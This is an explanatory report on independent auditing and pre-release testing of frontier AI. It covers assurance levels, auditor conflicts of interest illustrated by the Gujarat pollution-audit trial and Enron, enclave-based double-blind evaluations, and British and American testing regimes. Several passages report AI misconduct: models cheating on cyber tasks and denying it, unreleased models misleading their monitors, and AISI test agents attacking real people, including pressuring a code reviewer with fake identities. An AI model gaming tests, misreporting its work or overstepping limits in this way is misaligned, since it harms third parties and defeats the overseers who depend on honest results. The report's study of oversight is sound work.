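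At AAL-2 the auditor stays for months and relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She gets a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computers, and reports of past incidents. She also reads unredacted safety cases, the company's structured arguments that its systems are safe. She interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn whether decisions follow the rules. When she repeats some of Larkfield's biology tests, her scores are higher than the published one, and she finds the other five results in the logs. She can also use statistical patterns in the model's answers to check that customers get the same model she tested. But she has seen only samples, and she assumes that they are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. If her sample leaves out the research group, she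 won't find the private version.

At AAL-3, a lead auditor and a range of specialists have full access to every model, can interview anyone relevant, and watch decisions about training and release as the company makes them. They also track the company's use of computing power. At Larkfield, they find several weeks of heavy use that no declared model explains and trace it to the private version. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors, and an oversight body reads their unredacted reports. The auditors still assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

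A determined cheat could exploit the first assumption. If a Larkfield executive had tampered with the monitoring system, the weeks of training might never have appeared in it. AAL-4 auditors plan for this kind of cheating. Several independent teams inspect the buildings at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, check logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, though a new method of evasion might still get past them. Brundage and colleagues took this standard of proof from arms control and think it might one day be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Governments would probably have to take part.

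For now, the blueprint recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an example, it suggests counting a company as a leader if it had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. This advice is in tension with the blueprint's case for auditing whole companies. An AAL-1 auditor learns about one system and how the company's procedures applied to it, so Larkfield would pass the recommended minimum without the auditor discovering either of its secrets. An AAL-2 audit would probably uncover only the selective reporting.

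The cost estimates may be too low. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's cooperation in August 2026. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's small team spent about $400,000 on AI models alone, mostly to make sense of the huge volume of text the hacking agents had left behind. That would pay for a whole AAL-1 audit at the lower end of the range. The investigators also had to wonder whether the AI's account of the logs was accurate.

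A company that spends billions on a model can afford these audits. The larger concern is that careful companies could lose ground to competitors that avoid the expense, so the blueprint calls for every frontier company to take part.

### From the contract to the published report

An audit begins with a contract that sets its scope, its aims and the auditor's duties. One lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit, even if specialists in biology or security do much of the work. The agreed scope can limit what an audit finds. According to MINT Research, the terms that METR's investigators agreed with OpenAI excluded how the models' behaviour had arisen during training, so the investigation did not cover the cause. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they learn more, and want the report to list whatever the auditors left out or the company refused to show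 them.

Before testing, the auditor can pre-register her plan by writing down her questions, measurements and pass marks. Scientists do this so that they can't change their criteria after seeing the results. She then runs tests of her own design, checks that the system she is testing is the one in real use, and reads the records. The company should promise not to look at, keep or train on her test questions without her consent.

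Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. The blueprint provides for interviews from AAL-1 upwards, but at AAL-1 an auditor meets only a few key staff. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

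The company then sees the draft findings. It can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to her conclusions. It may also fix a problem before she publishes. She records its objections, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining dispute. These rights are fair to the company, but they also give it several chances to pressure an auditor who hopes for more work.

The final report states the audit's scope and assurance level, the auditor's conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and the recommended fixes. The board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. The public gets a summary, which the company may publish itself if the auditor attests that it is fair. This is a better safeguard than letting the company redact the report unchecked, because the auditor can refuse to vouch for a misleading summary.

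Readers may still take too much comfort from an audit. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, though the auditor has promised much less. The blueprint proposes printing the assurance level on every report to narrow this gap. Specialists will know what AAL-1 means, but a customer who hears that Larkfield has passed an independent audit probably won't, and Larkfield has little reason to explain.

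Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. Auditors should therefore state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, such as a particular model version and set of filters, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, and big training runs, releases and incidents as they happened. Software would continuously monitor the company's public-facing service.

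The blueprint is much vaguer about what should follow a bad report, which is a serious gap. It gives auditors no power to stop a release, and Brundage thinks that requiring government approval before deployment will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". Pressure to act on the findings would have to come from customers, insurers, investors or a separate law. Miranda Bogen, a former responsible-AI lead at Meta, thinks outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

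### Secrets on both sides

Auditors often most need the information that companies most want to protect. If it leaked, a hostile government could get a model's weights, or a competitor that uses the same auditor could learn the company's research plans. Arms inspectors face the same conflict, which specialists in that field call the transparency-security trade-off.

Many of the safeguards for companies' secrets are well established. Auditors can undergo background checks, work on the company's premises and use laptops that the company issues and monitors. They can read the most sensitive files in a "clean room", a closed environment of the kind that companies use to examine each other's secrets before a merger. Confidentiality agreements can carry penalties, and the audit team can divide the material so that no single member sees everything. Companies already open their secrets to accountants,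 prospective buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences, which is a good reason to doubt that outside access is simply too dangerous. But an auditor who sees only part of the material is poorly placed to notice how the parts fit together, which was the reason for auditing the whole company.

Zero-knowledge proofs may help with narrower questions. They let a company prove one statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they still take too much computing power for practical use at scale. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system read confidential files and pass on a summary that omits the secrets. The auditor would then have to trust the AI system's judgement about what to leave out.

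Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, but an evaluator who uses a company's API sends the company every question in readable form. The alternative is for the company to give the evaluator its model's weights, which almost never happens.

In August 2026, AVERI and Google tried a way around this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which AVERI couldn't see the weights of a Gemini model and Google couldn't see the questions. The test ran in an enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't see into. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. Google then loaded the encrypted model, and AVERI loaded the encrypted questions. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The questions came from an unused set belonging to MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks.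 Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* traced the method to a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. That trial used public questions and GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, so neither side had a real secret at stake, whereas both did in 2026.

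The protection was still incomplete. MINT Research explained that AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and that Google's own services verified the enclave. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's cheapest and fitted on a single chip. The partners estimated that encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing work, but the legal agreements and code review took far more effort. Google received a confidential report, and no score was published.

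Under the blueprint's definition, this was an evaluation, not an audit, because AVERI tested one model's answers and learned nothing about how Google makes decisions. Enclaves are a promising way to protect test questions, but they are much less useful for meeting minutes or engineers' concerns, which an auditor has to read or hear directly.

### What is still missing

Auditors need criteria to judge a company against, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria that were detailed enough for frontier AI. They noted that laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy without setting a standard for its quality. By September the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko. AVERI staff had helped to write AEF-1, a first standard for AI evaluators that covers areas including access and conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an "early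 'bronze standard'" and wants a gold standard.

Such a standard could come too soon, while the science of measuring AI risk is as immature as Toner described. If a standard locks in today's tests, companies will tune their models to pass them, whether or not the models become safer. The blueprint therefore proposes keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. It calls for an oversight body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal to police the auditors of listed companies. This body would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

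This would work well for facts that auditors can already check, such as whether a company reported all its test results. It is less convincing for judging whether a model is safe enough, because a broad goal leaves that to the auditor's opinion, and a company can look for an auditor whose opinion suits it.

There are also too few auditors. Few people have the knowledge of both AI and governance that the work requires, and the companies under audit can offer them far more money. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't properly audit a job that none of its members understand. Brundage told Kahn he would assemble "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. The paper suggests training graduate students and other academics to help.

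The authors prefer private auditors under public supervision to government auditors, because they doubt that most governments could recruit enough experts or keep up with the technology. Some auditors may avoid the riskiest companies for fear of being sued over a damaging report, so the authors propose limited legal protection for those who follow good practice. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) has since proposed a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

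When the paper appeared, nobody was forcing AI companies to hire auditors. Brundage hoped that business customers, investors and insurers would start to insist on audits. Insurers have leverage because some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies and could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. But a company that sells little or nothing to outsiders faces little of this pressure, even if it is training a very dangerous model.

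The authors recommend that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and they see a case for a wider legal duty. In other industries, governments often imposed such a duty only after people had died. The United States, for example, began requiring approval of new medicines after a sulfanilamide drug killed more than 100 people in 1937.

The top two levels also need technology that doesn't yet work at full scale. To give high assurance, an auditor has to know that nobody has left out anything important. A thief can also carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Researchers are working on ways to prove what a company used its chips for, and on one-way data links that could report on a data centre without letting an attacker in.

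In January 2026 the authors thought AI systems were "at least a few months" away from being able to undermine an audit through sophisticated scheming. By November, the insiders who spoke to Mills were already describing unreleased models that tried to mislead the people monitoring them.

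## An Indian pollution experiment and auditors paid by their clients

Even a skilled auditor with full access to a company may have reasons to write a false report. In most industries that use outside auditors, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

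### Audits that cost less than the tests

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each plant in the study had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditor made three visits of about a day each to measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, then sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

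Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, although the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors would sell a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

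The researchers sent independent engineers to re-measure pollution at plants that were still under these rules. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as in the top quarter of the legal range. The engineers found 59 per cent of plants over the limit and only 19 per cent in that top quarter. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because making up a legal reading was cheaper than taking a real one. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

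### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
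3. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the lottery gave them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement was not due to the scheme attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, where the engineers found only 14 per cent.

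The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

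The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator kept its harshest punishments for those plants, so a plant slightly over a limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when it found a plant more than ten times over a limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

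### The auditor's calculation

An auditor who finds a serious problem can lose money by reporting it or by hiding it. Let F be the profit she expects from the client in future, and q the chance that an honest report will cost her that work. Let P be what she loses if someone exposes a false report, and p the chance of exposure. If she cares only about money, she tells the truth when

p × P > q × F

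The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor finds that Larkfield's model gives dangerous help with biology. She expects $2 million in future profit from Larkfield and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an honest report would lose her the account, so honesty has an expected cost of $1.2 million. Being caught filing a false report would cost her $5 million in lost accreditation and other clients, but she puts the chance of that at 5 per cent. Her expected penalty is only $250,000, so she signs a false report.

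Random assignment reduces q to zero, because Larkfield no longer decides whether she gets another job. Re-checks raise p to 20 per cent in this example.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from an honest report | Expected penalty for a false one | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield chooses, no re-checks | $1.2 million | $250,000 | Lying |
| Random assignment only | $0 | $250,000 | Honesty |
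| Re-checks only | $1.2 million | $1 million | Lying |
| Assignment and re-checks | $0 | $1 million | Honesty |

Assignment alone seems to be enough only if the auditor isn't offered a large bribe and can't save much by skipping the work. If Larkfield offers her more than $250,000 on the side, perhaps as a consulting contract, lying becomes profitable again. If proper testing costs $400,000, she can also save that sum by making up the results, at an expected penalty of $250,000. Adding re-checks makes both unprofitable unless the bribe exceeds $1 million. With re-checks but no assignment, lying is still slightly profitable in this example, because a reputation for leniency is worth more than the expected penalty.

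The flat fee matters too, because an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the testing loses money by testing properly. Paying auditors for accuracy also penalizes inaccurate ones without a disciplinary hearing. In Gujarat, the highest and lowest rates differed by 17,500 rupees, more than a third of the average fee.

If re-checks instead caught 30 per cent of false reports, they would be enough without assignment. The Gujarat trial doesn't show how much each change contributed, because it compared only the full package with the old system. Separating the effects would have required extra groups, such as one with assignment but no re-checks, but the researchers judged their sample too small for that.

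Some evidence suggests that bonuses and re-checks each helped. The pollution levels in auditors' reports fell during the first year as plants cleaned up, then jumped when bonuses for accuracy began. Auditors under the old rules also reported more accurately after engineers unexpectedly re-checked one of their plants. This evidence is weaker than what the lottery provides, since something else could have changed at the same time.

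The formula also assumes that bias is deliberate. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that it is psychologically impossible for auditors deeply involved in a client's interests to stay impartial. If so, threats might do little, because the auditor would not realise that she was biased. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can still change what auditors report, at least when they are reading a number from an instrument.

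Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, the plants again pay the auditors, but the fee is fixed and software assigns them, so neither the plants nor officials choose who audits which plant. 3ie, which supported the study, adds in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that the scheme provides for experts to re-check the auditors' work.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require auditors to be assigned at random, although other clauses refer to audits that a project's owner assigns. The ministry left fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that payment can create.

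### Enron and its auditor

Financial auditors in the United States had a similar conflict of interest, with far more money involved. Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by $586 million. It had set up partnerships that seemed to insure it against losses on its investments, but the insurance depended mostly on Enron's own shares. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounting.

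Andersen also sold advice to Enron. Fox News (2015) describes a meeting in February 2001 at which Andersen staff noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and judged the risks manageable. A memo advised the lead auditor to check whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would accept the partnerships. He later told congressional investigators that nobody had checked.

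Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that the money had made the firm less vigilant. He said that Enron brought in less than 1 per cent of Andersen's fees, according to the magazine CFO. That is a reasonable defence of the firm as a whole, but a partner whose main client was Enron had much more to lose.

A committee of Enron's own board investigated the collapse and found evidence that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities". CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quoted an Andersen partner who dismissed the findings as a "self-review" meant to protect Enron's leaders. His objection to the committee was fair, but Andersen was supposed to have been the independent check on Enron.

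Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002 for destroying Enron documents. By the end of August the firm had gone out of business, according to the notes to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. The penalty, P in the formula, turned out to be the loss of the entire firm. Such a large penalty didn't prevent the failures, presumably because nobody at Andersen thought it likely.

### Inspecting the auditors

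Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that the January blueprint took as its model. The board inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine the auditors. The act also restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the act. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the American reform is closest to the "re-checks only" row of the table.

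PCAOB inspection seems to have improved audits. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of companies' safeguards against error and fraud. After inspectors found more faults in these audits, auditors responded by issuing more adverse opinions on their clients. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection did better work than auditors in countries where foreign governments blocked it.

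*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that markets reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

DeFond and Lennox noted that the auditing profession was harshly critical of the inspections, and that earlier research had generally found little evidence that they improved audits in the United States. A later review, *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, concluded that the weight of the evidence favours inspections. But researchers in this field can't send an engineer to repeat the measurements, as Duflo and colleagues could, so they have to infer the quality of an audit from signs such as adverse opinions and market reactions.

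The chance of catching a bad auditor also depends on politics. In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362 million, as CFO Dive reported. A board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that inspectors were finding fewer deficiencies, which could justify spending less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raised the possibility that inspectors were under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. Either better audits or more lenient inspections could explain the drop in reported deficiencies.

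In April the board's chair proposed using audit firms' internal assessments to decide which audits to inspect. He said this might allow more inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). It would also give the firms some influence over that choice.

### Where AI is similar, and where it isn't

AI companies usually choose their own outside reviewers, who therefore have the same reason to please the companies they review. The 80 per cent figure should not be carried over to AI, because Gujarat's old system was so corrupt that almost any serious reform would have improved it. But other industries have milder versions of the problem. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies the Gujarat result to AI, cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.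 It also cites evidence that financial auditors do worse work for clients who show interest in buying other services from them. An AI evaluator who hopes to sell the company more testing or advice faces a similar temptation.

Brundage and colleagues propose limits on side work and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. The AEF-1 standard also requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a client. Disclosure alerts readers to the dependence, but an auditor who upsets the company still loses the same fees. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add conflict-of-interest rules to federal law. Critics have raised similar doubts about METR's independence.

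Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to stop paying their auditors directly. Industry could still cover the cost instead of taxpayers. The PCAOB is funded mainly by a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, and Gujarat's plants now pay a fixed charge. AI companies could likewise pay into a fund without choosing which auditor gets the money.

Re-checking auditors' work is much harder in AI. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, with the same equipment, and compare the result with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Pollution varies from day to day, so the researchers judged each auditor on an average across nine measures. AI has few agreed measures of danger and no equivalent limit. If one evaluator finds that Larkfield's model can help an amateur make a weapon and another doesn't, the second may be lying, or she may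 be worse at drawing out what the model can do. Punishing every disagreement would hurt honest auditors and encourage them to copy one another.

Re-checks would still work well for the factual parts of an AI audit, such as how many days the virologists worked. But better incentives do little to help an auditor who doesn't know how to look for the danger. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists this as a separate risk, because an auditor who lacks the knowledge or capacity to test a system properly may pass it in good faith.

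The market for AI audits is also very small. In the first year of the trial, 42 firms were auditing the Gujarat plants, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it needed. Only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, and few organisations can examine their models in depth. A specialist auditor might lose half its income by upsetting one company, which makes F very large. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat. With only three auditors to choose from, for example, the same one would soon be assigned to the same company again.

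Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely do with AI companies. They also think having few auditors in a market can strengthen their incentive to protect a reputation for good work. But American financial auditing had only a handful of big firms, and Andersen still acted dishonestly.

A public body could appoint private auditors to AI companies. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects this to reduce conflicts of interest and draw on a wider range of skills, but warns that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays. Private auditors might also see less than a government agency could, especially where national security is involved.

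Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because an honest audit report could lead the regulator to close them. Most reviewers of AI companies have no regulator that can act on their reports in this way.

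## Testing models before release, by outside evaluators and governments

The oldest form of external review of frontier AI is a short test before launch. A company gives an outside body access to a nearly finished model, and the testers spend a few days or weeks looking for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They can warn the company but have no power to stop a release, and the company decides what to do about the results. The testers include nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in Britain and the United States.

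### What the testers get

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry group's member companies assess a model in two stages. Staff first measure what the model can do, then check whether its safeguards work, and outsiders can help at either stage. The evaluator who switched off refusals in Larkfield's model and recruited volunteers for a laboratory task was measuring capability. She would have been testing the safeguards if she had left the refusals on and tried to get past them.

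The tests have become harder to build. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier evaluations questioned a model as a chatbot user would. Current models also work as agents, which take long chains of actions with software tools. To test an agent, an evaluator may need to build a simulated computer network and then work out what the agent did in it.

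*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. The think tank IAPS made the same complaint in *Evaluation Awareness* on behalf of METR, Apollo and the American government's testers. Short deadlines matter because users will have months to find tricks that testers missed in two weeks. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

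Companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Of the 519 traceable evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped to test. Gujarat's reform removed this conflict of interest. A nonprofit evaluator's contract determines what it may publish, so the public often learns of its work from the company's own system card.

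### The British and American institutes

Britain's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its testing team in November 2023, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The major companies give AISI their models under voluntary agreements, as Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reported. Unlike ordinary customers, AISI can also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests.

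AISI publishes some unflattering results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July test in which AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when the testers asked. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so testers have to examine how it reached its answers as well as its score.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street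 Journal cited by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) listed the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

The American and British governments' interests can conflict. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". Neither company had replied to Kelly by publication. It was the second time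 in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. AISI cannot insist on access under a voluntary agreement, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies and, it seems, of the American government.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The American policy grew out of alarm about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. President Trump was due to sign an order on testing such models on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the ceremony because he feared the text would endanger America's lead over China. He signed a new version on 2 June without an audience (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). An earlier outline had asked companies for 90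 days of access before public release (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026), but the signed order asks for at most 30.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of tests, whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model".
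2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports generally described them as coming before public release. The release to partners can happen much earlier than the public one. In June, two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic was still limiting it to selected organisations.

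The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, so a company may decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the testers find. It also covers only hacking, so Larkfield's model could give excellent help with a biological weapon and still fall outside it. CAISI doesn't appear in the text, although its parent department has a consulting role.

This is weak as a safety review, but the government can still make good use of the results. The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find and fix software flaws together. If officials learn that a new model can break into a common type of server, a month's notice gives them time to fix some servers before criminals get similar tools.

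US officials finished the details of the voluntary AI safety tests in early August, about when they were due. A White House official did not immediately explain how the government would measure the models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, the White House went over the framework with invited companies. It planned to show the details only to companies taking part (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

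Smaller AI companies objected. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree on regulation. The groups accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They added that Congress needed the framework to write a law. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

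The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders wouldn't learn which companies were covered, what criteria the testers used or who the trusted partners were. Its analyst Juan Londoño had told O'Brien in June that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

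Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because they may reveal how to attack real systems, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who must be invited, how long a test lasts or who reads the result. If those rules are secret, a company that suspects unfair treatment can't show it, and the public can't tell whether a test was thorough or brief.

### A test that reached real people

AISI has published a much fuller account of one of its own tests, because the test went wrong. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a task such as finding protected data. To compare a new range with an existing one, the institute ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers gave the models open internet access and turned off the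 developers' cyber filters to measure their full capabilities.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that in 10 of the runs, agents had gone beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of lasting harm.

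By these numbers, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3 per cent. Neither figure predicts how the models behave in ordinary use, because the customers' versions have filters and because AISI had set some of the tasks up wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

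AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of the work around 1 October, after it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also planned to have METR review the incident independently. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) quoted the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as warning that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

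AISI's incident report lists only changes to AISI's own work and none by Anthropic or OpenAI, though AISI said it was continuing to investigate with both companies.

### Whether companies act on what testers find

In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three co-authors published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper and the first large count of how companies respond to outside evaluations. They gathered 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 findings. They kept the 211 that reported a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, using the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

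They then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a specific measure proportionate to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86 per cent. They also checked whether policymakers had taken up any of the 211 hazards and found 40 cases, only one of which involved binding action.

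Companies may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of warnings recorded as unanswered. The study would have counted a company as not responding if it fixed a fault quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. The sample also contains only published reports, including academic work on models already in use. When an institute privately warns a developer before a release, the warning and the fix may both stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding and privately reporting problems before release, which developers then fixed, and the study would probably have missed many of these cases.

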